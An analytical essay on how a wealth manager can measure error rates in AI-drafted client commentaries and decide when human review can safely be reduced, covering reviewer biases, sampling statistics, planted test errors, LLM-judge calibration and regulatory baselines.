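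The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble the first months of a successful AI rollout. A reviewer at the wealth manager who has approved several hundred accurate commentaries has much more reason to trust the next one than these radiologists had. But the suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real product.

Some of this bias has little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate regardless of its label, so a junior analyst's draft could mislead a reviewer in the same way. But a junior analyst writes a few drafts a week, and the reviewer learns which subjects that analyst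 finds difficult.

### Confirmation bias

People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe. A reviewer who reads an AI draft before the evidence starts with the draft's answer in mind and may look for reasons to agree with it. *Source-Dependent Deference* also cites research on older cancer-detection software in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had spotted without help.

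*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple procedures could reduce this effect. The research is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

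Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. If 98% of a firm's drafts are correct, a procedure that makes reviewers more sceptical will mostly make them doubt correct drafts, which takes extra time and may introduce new mistakes.

In the second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, and some also followed the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong.

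The participants weren't experts, so a financial professional might do better. Still, the same thing could happen with a portfolio commentary. If the model writes that a share fell 8% because of weak demand in China, a reviewer who searches for the company's name with "weak demand in China" will probably find an article mentioning both, even if something else caused the fall.

### Time pressure

If comparing a claim with a record takes 30 seconds, the wealth manager needs 20 minutes to check a commentary of 40 claims, or about 3,300 hours for all 10,000 commentaries. That is a quarter's work for about seven full-time reviewers. With only two reviewers, the firm could still truthfully say that a person had reviewed every commentary, but each would get about five and a half minutes, or eight seconds per claim.

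Senior radiologists who review reports in large Chinese hospitals each check an average of more than 100 a day, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. Over an eight-hour day, that allows less than five minutes per report.

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports a journalism case study in which creators used an AI tool to prepare scripts for short news videos. An editor traced 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI. The creators had accepted these errors and filmed the videos. The researchers suggest that many people on a deadline skim AI text without checking it carefully, though the study did not compare rushed creators with unhurried ones.

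*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how an AI reviewer's catch rate changed with the number of facts it could look up in each faulty draft. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers would have different catch rates, but one who checks only three claims in a 40-claim commentary also has little chance of finding an error in the other 37.

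### Rare errors

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target, somewhat like screening luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. When few images contain a target, people learn that "nothing here" is almost always the right answer and stop looking sooner.

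Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that this effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct a hasty answer, which suggested that some misses were slips of the finger. Wolfe's group then found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches, even when they could correct their answers.

The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed about 12%.

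All these people were searching images, which is different from reading a document. A reviewer can search a document more systematically by checking each figure against a record. But a reviewer who reads a commentary looking for anything that seems wrong is doing something quite similar to the volunteers, and will usually find nothing.

### How a better drafter can weaken review

A more accurate model gives its reviewer more reason to trust it and fewer errors to practise on. Biro and colleagues write that complacency about automation increases with its reliability, and suggest that the doctors in their study may have been less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Yet 22% of those drafts were faulty, and a firm would hope for a much lower rate from a system it planned to trust.

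Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, checking every line of a draft took 27 minutes, and each missed error meant 10 hours (600 minutes) lost. Full checking was therefore worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600). The AI reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the researchers told it that the error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 30%. Human reviewers have an even stronger incentive to skip checks, because they spend the time checking while the client or the firm bears most of the loss from an error.

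Better drafting usually still reduces the number of errors that reach clients. Suppose that 10% of the wealth manager's drafts contain a material error and reviewers catch 60% of those. Of the 1,000 faulty commentaries, 400 go out. A new model cuts the error rate to 2%, but the reviewers relax and now catch only 30%. Clients receive 140 faulty commentaries, down from 400. If the reviewers had still caught 60%, clients would have received 80.

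The fall in the detection rate also makes the firm's records harder to interpret. In this example, reviewers find 60 faulty commentaries a quarter and 140 reach clients. Reviewers would also find 60 if only 0.75% of drafts were faulty and they caught 80% of the faulty ones, but then only 15 would reach clients. A low count of errors found could mean good drafts or poor review, so it is weak evidence for passing a stage gate.

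### Errors on the page

An error in the text at least gives the reviewer something to check. In law, Williams's examples include invented citations and misquoted sources, which a lawyer can check against a legal database. In finance, the equivalents are a wrong return or a fee that doesn't match the client's account.

Experienced reviewers also miss errors in AI drafts. In November 2022, the technology news site CNET began publishing AI-drafted explainers on personal finance. CNET said that its editors reviewed and fact-checked each one before publication. In January 2023, after the news site Futurism drew attention to the articles and their mistakes, CNET audited all 77 and, according to The Verge, issued corrections on 41.

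One article said that someone who deposited $10,000 at 3% annual interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. The saver would earn only $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. A reviewer could find this error by thinking briefly about the sentence, without specialist knowledge or a source document. It may have survived because $10,300 is the correct balance, so the figure looks familiar to anyone skimming the page.

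Not all 41 corrections fixed material errors. Some fixed incomplete company names or vague language, and others replaced phrases that weren't original. CNET's model is also several generations out of date. The case is still relevant because the editing was partly at fault, and editors have changed less than models.

### Omissions

Williams argues that finding an omission in a legal document requires redoing the work the AI tool was meant to do. To check whether a brief has overlooked an important precedent, a lawyer has to research the question again. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't be enough, even in principle.

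*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, between a quarter and a third of each. The experiment included only four faulty drafts, so this comparison is only weak evidence. *For the record*, by contrast, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

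Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they have the source at hand. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians who read AI notes next to the source document found only 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues regard this figure as an optimistic upper limit.

In earlier audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, reported a share of only 23.1% after a strict process for confirming each error. About 15% of the notes still contained a confirmed omission. Much of the variation between audits may come from how auditors decide what a note should have included, and a firm that measures its own omissions will have to make the same decision.

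Williams's argument is strongest when there is no obvious limit to what a draft might omit. A reviewer of a research note can't be sure that it mentions every important risk without going back to the company's filings. The argument is weaker for a periodic statement, because the FCA's rules list most of what a retail client must receive. A reviewer can check for those items without rewriting the statement. But that check won't catch commentary that fails to mention that a fund had suspended withdrawals.

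Software doesn't easily solve this problem, since *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found that the seven planted errors no AI system caught were all omissions.

### Which remedies have measured effects

Warnings are easy to add but don't seem to do much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A banner reminding the wealth manager's reviewers that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

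**Source links** beside each claim should make checking faster. If a link cuts the time per claim from 30 seconds to 10, the wealth manager needs about 1,100 hours a quarter for full review instead of 3,300. The result for clinicians who had the source document next to the note is encouraging, but it comes from a different task and doesn't show how much having the source helped. None of the studies described here compared reviewers with and without links.

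Links also can't point reviewers to omissions, because the software can attach them only to claims in the draft. Similarly, the CT reporting software in Acosta's trial highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, which would help a radiologist question an invented finding but not notice a missing one.

**Checklists** address that problem more directly. A question like "Is the total of fees here?" gives the reviewer something definite to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers detected more omissions when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. The same method might help people, but the researchers didn't test it on them. A checklist can become a formality if a reviewer ticks every box after one quick reading.

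**Planted test errors** have better evidence behind them, at least for searching images. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when these became rare again. In a related method, airport software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

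Planted errors also let a firm measure its detection rate directly, which ordinary review can't do. If the wealth manager plants 50 errors in a quarter and its reviewers catch 35, its estimated detection rate is 70%. It needs a reliable way to remove the errors before release, and under post-use review it would have to plant them in copies.

The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. *RadMatch* planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. A firm should therefore have someone independent grade its test errors first, or it may measure how well its reviewers catch trivial mistakes.

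**Independent drafting** means reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Like reading both arguments in Recchia's experiment, answering first reduces deference but doesn't necessarily improve judgment.

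Writing a full commentary first would also defeat the purpose of using AI. More quickly, the reviewer could look at the client's records for two minutes, note the main points that a fair commentary should cover, and use those notes as a checklist specific to that client. This seems promising for catching omissions, but it is untested.

**Second reviewers** help most when they make different mistakes from the first. If two people each catch a third of faulty drafts and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 56%, because 1 − (2/3)<sup>2</sup> = 0.56. In practice their misses will overlap, since both read the same persuasive text. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved the draft has another reason to approve it.

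In Litvak's test, the errors that different AI reviewers caught overlapped only partly. The best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. It is uncertain how far this applies to people. According to the study of Chinese hospitals, having two radiologists read each report is slow and expensive. The study also cites evidence that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors.

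A wealth manager with a limited budget would probably gain most from planting errors in drafts, because it could also use them to test whether any of the other remedies worked for its own reviewers.

### Would accountable professionals do better?

A reasonable objection to most of this evidence is that a doctor in a simulation has little to lose. Someone who signs a real document may face a complaint, a fine or the end of their career, so they probably read more carefully.

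Some evidence supports this view. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials, doctors used few of the AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of the ones they used. By contrast, in Biro's simulation, more than a third of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests, the kinds of detail that matter most. They also spent effort turning paragraphs into bullet points and moving text between headings.

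These studies record what clinicians changed but can't show which errors they missed, because nobody knew in advance which drafts were wrong. Doctors in Biro's study also edited some of the faulty drafts and left the errors in.

Correction habits also vary widely among people with the same professional duties. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK family doctors who used AI to write notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, while 16% said they corrected 10% of it or less. Some of the second group may use better software or see simpler cases, and others may not be reading closely.

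Lawyers have strong reasons to check AI drafts, because they sign their filings and courts can punish them for false ones. Williams cites a database that lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal cases. In one, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Personal liability and a written policy therefore don't always prevent false filings. The database doesn't count the errors that lawyers caught, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

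Real work also has pressures that experiments leave out. A reviewer at a wealth manager has other tasks, a quarter-end deadline and perhaps years of experience in which almost every draft was fine. The breast-screening study is the best evidence on this point because it tested radiologists during their normal work, where they missed more cancers than in the artificial session. Accountability probably makes reviewers more careful, but working conditions may cancel some or all of the benefit.

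*From authoring to editing*, a 2026 paper on training doctors to use AI notes, reports that the published evidence doesn't establish whether clinicians review these notes well, or at all. Most studies measure time saved and how burdened doctors feel. Firms often track how many drafts reviewers accept without changes, but Williams points out that a high acceptance rate may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

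## What accuracy evidence can justify a step

Before the wealth manager stops reading every commentary, it needs to know how often the drafts are wrong and have a written limit on that error rate. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Published rates vary partly because some models are worse than others and partly because researchers count different things. A limit of 1% therefore means little until the firm decides what counts as one item, which mistakes count and who judges them.

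### Errors per claim and errors per commentary

The lowest of those rates appears to come from a study by Asgari and colleagues. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. A typical note has many sentences, so the share of notes with at least one hallucination was probably much higher.

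The wealth manager faces the same problem of units. For a commentary of 40 claims, the formula given earlier for independent errors produces these results:

| Accuracy per claim | Commentaries with at least one wrong claim | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33.1% | 3,310 |
| 99.5% | 18.2% | 1,817 |
| 99.9% | 3.9% | 392 |
| 99.95% | 2.0% | 198 |
| 99.975% | 1.0% | 100 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy, measured per claim, for a system that makes a mistake in almost one commentary in five. To keep faulty commentaries to 1%, the system would have to get no more than one claim in 4,000 wrong.

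This conversion is only a rough guide because real errors can cluster, as they did in the Codex memos. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports another test, in which an average of 2.35% of the generated text was hallucinated, but only 28 of the 327 documents (8.56%) contained any hallucination. On average, more than a quarter of the text in those 28 must have been hallucinated.

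The firm should therefore count faulty commentaries directly. Counts per claim still help show which kinds of statement go wrong. For example, Haque and colleagues tested four AI research tools and found that each tool's cited sources supported a smaller share of its numerical claims than of its descriptive ones.

### Which mistakes count and who decides

Not every wrong claim is a material error. In the Asgari study, 44% of hallucinations were significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. Counting only those lowers the rate from 1.47% to about 0.65% of sentences. The wealth manager could also count only material errors, but it should define them before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team with a launch date approaching can turn a fail into a pass by reclassifying a few errors.

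Even with written definitions, graders can disagree about how serious an error is. For *One note in three*, the audit of AI-written clinical notes, a doctor on the research team regraded 20 confirmed errors, agreeing with 16 of the original grades and rating the other four as more serious. An independent clinician tended to grade errors as less serious.

The choice of judge can matter even more. The same researchers took 1,295 suspected errors from 115 notes and had AI models decide which were genuine. When they told one model to reject a suspected error if it could defensibly do so, it confirmed 9.3% of them, and 27.8% of the notes had at least one confirmed error. When they told the same model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%, and 96.5% of the notes had at least one. A model from another company, given the first set of instructions, confirmed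 errors in 54.8% of the notes.

The notes were identical, but a gate that allowed errors in up to 30% of them would have passed the system under one judge and failed it under the other two. The researchers don't treat any of these figures as the true rate.

Human judgment isn't a fixed standard either. *One note in three* cites a study in which ten clinicians, asked whether flagged errors were genuine, agreed only fairly well after allowing for chance. When Haque's team compared three AI judges with human experts on the quality of research reports, GPT-5's judgments matched the experts' 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54% and Claude Sonnet 4's 31%. Those models are now old, and quality is more subjective than whether a fee is correct, but a firm still needs to test its AI judge before relying on its scores.

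The firm also needs a rule for claims that nobody can verify. In Haque's test, 17.3% of the claims in the output of Google's tool were missing from the cited sources, and another 13.1% were impossible to check, often because the link was too general. The tool's error rate is therefore about 17% or 30%, depending on whether the uncheckable claims count as errors. The wealth manager has the records for its own clients, so it could reasonably count any factual claim without a supporting record as an error.

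### Accuracy, compliance and agreement

A commentary can be accurate without being compliant. All 40 claims may match the records while the text omits total fees or describes a poor quarter too cheerfully to be balanced. Issues that FINRA's staff commonly raise include misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and the way a firm presents performance. A check of individual facts could miss all of these. Conversely, a holding value that is wrong by a few pence is inaccurate but unlikely to break a rule.

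Agreement with a reviewer is weaker evidence than a check against the records. In *One note in three*, two clinicians separately reviewed samples of possible errors, including some that the AI judges had rejected. One clinician accepted 29 of 30 as genuine and the other accepted all 16. The researchers couldn't tell whether nearly all the possible errors were real or clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to confirm. The 91% agreement rate in Doctronic's prescription pilot has a similar weakness.

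The wealth manager therefore needs one pass mark for factual errors and another for missing or unbalanced content. It can record how often reviewers approve drafts, but a high approval rate shouldn't be enough to justify relaxing review.

### How many clean commentaries are enough

Suppose the firm picks *n* commentaries at random, checks them perfectly and finds no errors. If the true share of faulty commentaries is *r*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

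1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

A system with an error rate above this bound would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

| Random commentaries checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Finding no faulty commentaries in a sample of 250, the number of patients in Doctronic's first phase, would still be consistent with about 120 faulty ones in every 10,000.

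A good system can also fail a test on a small sample. If only 0.1% of drafts are faulty, a sample of 299 still has a 26% chance of including at least one faulty draft. Repeating the test until a sample is clean weakens the evidence. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about an 18% chance of passing at least one of four quarterly tests. The gate's rules should specify in advance how many attempts the firm can make and how it will combine the results.

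If the sample contains errors, the firm needs more commentaries to support the same conclusion. To show an error rate below 1%, it needs 473 commentaries if one is faulty, 628 if two are and 773 if three are. One faulty commentary among 299 gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the error rate. The firm should choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors together, before anyone starts reading.

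A small accuracy test leaves a wide margin of error. *AnalysisBank* (2026), which presents a system for writing financial reports, includes a human check of 150 claims from each of two versions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the source contradicted seven claims (4.7%), with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9% if the claims were independent. With the small model Qwen3-8B, it contradicted 23 (15.3%). A firm that changes its underlying model can't assume that its old test results still apply.

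### When commentaries are not alike

The formula assumes that every commentary is equally likely to be faulty and that errors occur independently of each other, but neither assumption is likely to be true.

In *One note in three*, the share of notes with a confirmed error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across four sets of consultations, so the overall rate of 31.3% depended on how many notes the researchers took from each set.

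Small groups, such as the 2% of clients who invest with borrowed money, take longer to test. Checking all 200 of their commentaries for one quarter gives fewer than the 299 clean results needed for a 1% bound, so the firm would have to continue into a second quarter before it had enough evidence to relax review for that group.

Errors can also spread from a shared source. If 50 clients hold the same fund and the firm's records contain the wrong benchmark for it, all 50 commentaries may be wrong. Suppose the firm checks 300 commentaries in 30 groups of ten, each group based on the same model portfolio. Statisticians adjust for correlated errors by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within it. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the 300 commentaries provide only as much information as about 107 independent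 ones. Finding no errors would then show an error rate below about 2.8% instead of 1%.

In his analysis of legal AI, Williams makes the more basic objection that each generated document is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from a defined population. He concludes that statistical methods don't apply and a judgment about one output doesn't generalise. This is a strong argument against trusting a one-off legal brief on the basis of past results, but a much weaker one when the same system writes 10,000 commentaries from the same kinds of record. Reviewers can use a sample to estimate how many of those commentaries are faulty, but not to tell whether a particular client's is.

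A 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association permits lawyers to verify an AI tool's output less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams, who cites the opinion, warns that experience with one task may not carry over to another, and that a model's performance can change under the same name.

### From draft errors to released errors

Clients care about the commentaries they receive, so a gate should also consider what review removes. Let *p* be the share of drafts with a material error, *f* the share that the firm selects at random for review before release, and *d* the detection rate. Reviewers see a share *f* of the faulty drafts and catch a share *d* of those, so they remove *f* × *d* of all the faulty drafts. The released-error rate *r* is what remains:

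*r* = *p*(1 − *f* × *d*)

This assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch without adding new ones, and that the firm then releases the corrected commentary.

The following figures are illustrative. They continue the earlier example in which 2% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 30% of those.

| Review before release | Faulty drafts that reviewers see | Faulty drafts they catch | Faulty commentaries released | Released-error rate |
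|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 1.40% |
| A random 10% | 20 | 6 | 194 | 1.94% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.00% |

Post-use review belongs in the last row, even if a person later reads every commentary, because all 200 faulty ones reach clients first.

Moving from full review to 10% review releases 54 more faulty commentaries a quarter when reviewers catch 30% of faulty drafts. If they caught 90%, the firm would release 20 under full review and 182 under 10% review, an increase of 162. Relaxing review adds fewer faulty commentaries when reviewers catch few of them, so a firm that finds its reviewers contribute little should consider improving their work before concluding that it can do without them.

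With fewer commentaries to read, reviewers could spend longer on each. The two reviewers in the earlier example had about five and a half minutes per commentary, and they would have about 55 minutes if they read only 1,000. If the extra time raised their detection rate to 90%, they would catch 18 of the 20 faulty drafts in their sample, which would give the firm a much better estimate of its error rate. But clients would receive 182 faulty commentaries, compared with 140 under the hurried full review.

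### How a 1% gate can pass a 2% system

In this example, reviewers under full review find 60 faulty drafts among 10,000, an observed error rate of 0.6%. The system would pass a gate that requires an observed rate below 1%, even though 2% of its drafts are faulty and 1.4% of released commentaries still contain a material error.

To estimate the true draft error rate, the firm has to divide the observed rate by the detection rate. If its reviewers catch only 30% of faulty drafts, an observed rate of 0.6% gives an estimated true rate of 2% (0.6% ÷ 0.3), and the observed rate has to be below 0.3% for the true rate to be below 1%.

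Clean samples need the same adjustment. If these reviewers find nothing wrong in 299 commentaries, this shows only that the draft error rate is below about 3.3%. They would have to find nothing wrong in 998 to support a limit of 1%. A stage gate that omits the detection rate could therefore allow more than three times the error rate it appears to allow.

### Estimating the detection rate

**Planted errors** give the most direct estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, but a small test leaves a wide margin of error. If reviewers catch 15 out of 50, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 44%. Dividing the observed error rate of 0.6% by those bounds puts the true draft error rate between 1.4% and 3.1%. That whole range is above 1%, so the system shouldn't pass a 1% gate.

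*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a way to create realistic errors in financial documents. Experts wrote "error seeds" based on common mistakes in real documents. A language model then generated errors of those kinds in short passages, so that very long documents also had errors spread evenly through them. The wealth manager could take seeds from its own error log, but the log contains only mistakes that someone noticed. Tests based on it alone would probably be too easy and make reviewers look better than they are.

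**Independent re-checking** uses real errors. After the normal review, a separate team takes a random 1,000 of the approved commentaries and compares every claim with the records, without knowing what the first reviewers wrote. If the team finds 14 faulty commentaries, about 140 probably remain among all 10,000. The first reviewers caught 60, so their detection rate was about 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. At 30 seconds a claim, the re-check takes about 330 hours, a tenth of the time needed to check all 10,000 commentaries that carefully.

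The second team will miss some errors too. If two teams read the same commentaries independently, the firm can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose each team finds 60 faulty commentaries, and 18 of them are the same. The estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 18, or 200. But if both teams tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, they might share 36 findings, and the estimate would fall to 100 even though the drafts were the same. The method tends to undercount errors that are hard for everyone to see.

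**Correcting for false alarms** is also necessary if the checker sometimes flags good commentaries, as an LLM judge may. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by adding the faulty items that the checker correctly flags to the good ones that it wrongly flags. Applied to errors, it becomes:

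true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of good commentaries that the checker correctly clears. The firm estimates specificity and the detection rate from a calibration set, a collection of commentaries whose errors are already known. If the checker raises no false alarms, specificity is 1 and the formula reduces to the observed rate divided by the detection rate.

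Suppose an LLM judge flags 4% of the commentaries, and in tests it caught 80% of faulty ones and cleared 97% of good ones. The estimated error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.77, or 1.3%. If the judge actually clears 98% of good commentaries, the estimate becomes 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or 2.6%. A change of one percentage point in specificity doubles the estimate because most of the flags are false alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction becomes less reliable as the judge gets weaker, because the denominator shrinks. The correction can also introduce bias if the calibration set doesn't match the live documents. A firm that replaces its drafting model should therefore recalibrate the judge, since the new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

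### How often people get it wrong

A gate of 1% might be far stricter than the firm's existing process, or far looser. FINRA's Notice 26-14 offers a rough human baseline. For 2023–2025, FINRA reports that its staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had to file before first use and 172,898 that they had to file afterwards. It found 24% of the first group and 10% of the second non-compliant. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so all of these should already have passed a qualified person's review.

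The difference between 24% and 10% doesn't show that filing early leads to worse communications. New broker-dealers made 1,295 of the pre-use filings, and 69% of those were non-compliant. Without them, the non-compliance rate for pre-use filings would be about 6%.

These filings include only what firms had to file, and a few firms file far more than the rest, so the filings aren't a random sample of what firms send to clients. About 87% of the post-use filings concerned investment companies such as mutual funds, whereas firms wouldn't have to file most private portfolio commentaries.

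FINRA also counts a communication as non-compliant for any violation, substantive or technical, so a badly placed disclosure counts the same as a false performance claim. The 10% figure therefore can't be compared directly with a 1% limit on material errors.

This figure is closest to the released-error rate, *r*, for communications that mostly went through ordinary human approval. It isn't an error rate for AI either, because the data doesn't separate AI-drafted communications from others. It also can't be used to judge how good the drafts or the principals were. For example, 10% of communications would be non-compliant after review if 20% of drafts were non-compliant and principals caught half of them, or if 12.5% were non-compliant and principals caught a fifth.

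The wealth manager needs its own baseline. It could mix commentaries that its staff wrote in earlier quarters with AI-drafted ones, remove anything that identifies the author, and have the same people check both. *One note in three* describes a similar comparison by a company that sells AI note-taking software. The company found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same appointments. Without the doctors' figure, a reader might attribute all of the 31% to AI, when some of it may reflect a strict definition of hallucination.

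### Whether AI should match people or beat them

The argument for requiring AI only to match human accuracy is that a stricter test can leave clients worse off. If AI-drafted commentaries contain no more errors than the old ones and arrive two weeks earlier, rejecting them for being imperfect makes clients wait longer without reducing errors. Williams also lists comparison with existing practice as a requirement for evaluating legal AI.

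A fair comparison between staff and AI has to cover the whole process, including review. Suppose 3% of the commentaries staff drafted had errors and colleagues caught half of these, so 1.5% went out with errors. Only 2% of the AI system's drafts have errors, but reviewers check just 10% of its drafts and catch 30% of the faulty ones they check, so 1.94% go out with errors. Clients therefore receive more faulty commentaries under the AI process, even though its drafts are more accurate.

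Showing that one process is better than another also takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need to check about 2,300 commentaries from each process. A firm that checks 100 from each and finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the two processes are equally good.

There are good reasons to require AI to make fewer errors than people. A faulty instruction can affect thousands of commentaries on the same day, while a tired analyst may make a mistake in only one. AI also lets a firm produce more documents, so the number of faulty ones can rise even if the error rate stays the same. A firm that has removed most of its reviewers may also take longer to notice when performance gets worse. A margin below the human error rate gives some protection against all three risks.

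Neither comparison suits the worst errors. A commentary that reports a large loss as a gain, or includes another client's holdings, isn't acceptable just because staff used to make the same mistake. FINRA's content standards likewise set no acceptable rate of misleading communications, and its finding that 10% of filings were non-compliant doesn't make that rate lawful.

An absolute limit on severe errors is therefore sensible, but sampling can't show that a very low limit is being met. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the firm would need to check almost 30,000 commentaries, its entire output for nine months, and find no severe errors. It would do better to prevent those errors by design, for example by having ordinary software insert the returns and block any account number that doesn't belong to the client. If it can't prevent a severe error or detect it reliably in software, it has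 a strong reason to keep having a person check the commentaries where that error could occur.

For ordinary material errors, the wealth manager could combine a fixed limit with a human comparison. Its gate for moving from full review to 10% might require all of the following:

- In a random sample of 1,000 drafts, taken across two quarters with no change of model or instructions, no more than three contain a material error.
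- Independent checkers compare every claim and required item with the records, and tests with planted errors show that they catch at least 80% of faulty drafts.
- The estimated released-error rate under 10% review is no higher than the measured rate for the firm's earlier human-written commentaries.
- The sample contains no severe errors, and portfolios with borrowed money stay under full review until they have enough results of their own.

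Finding three faulty drafts in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.77%. Dividing by the minimum detection rate of 80% raises it to 0.97%, so the result would support a draft error rate below 1%, provided that errors in the sample are largely independent. The 2% system in the earlier example would almost certainly fail, because checkers who catch 80% of faulty drafts would be expected to find about 16.

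## Automated checks that decide which drafts a person sees

If 2% of drafts are faulty, about 980 of the 1,000 commentaries in a random 10% sample have nothing wrong with them. Exception routing is meant to send reviewers the faulty drafts instead, so the firm needs to know what each automated check can miss.

### One draft through the checks

Suppose the wealth manager's model writes: "Your portfolio returned 2.1% after fees, ahead of its benchmark. Shares in your largest holding fell 8% because of weak demand in China. We expect a better quarter ahead." According to the firm's records, the portfolio returned 2.1% before fees and 1.8% after them, and the benchmark returned 1.9%. The draft also does not mention that one of the client's funds has suspended withdrawals.

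Software starts by comparing each number with the records. A crude version would search the records for the draft's 2.1%, find it and pass the sentence. A better one identifies the number as a return after fees, checks that field and finds 1.8%. It can also recalculate the comparison with the benchmark and find that the portfolio actually trailed it. Ordinary software is good at this arithmetic, and *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a paper on AI evaluators, suggests that an LLM judge should use a calculator to recompute totals. A pass shows only that the draft's numbers match the records, and the records may be wrong.

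The next tests are for required disclosures and banned claims. A test can check whether a draft states the total fees, and a firm that bans forecasts can search for phrases such as "we expect". But a word list would miss a forecast such as "brighter months lie ahead", and a draft can include a risk warning and contradict it in the next sentence.

Language models can help write more complex rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) used a model to turn financial statutes and enforcement cases into logical conditions that a separate program could test. The generated code was correct for 86.2% of 87 cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. One wrong rule could let thousands of bad drafts through, so a person should check each rule before the firm uses it.

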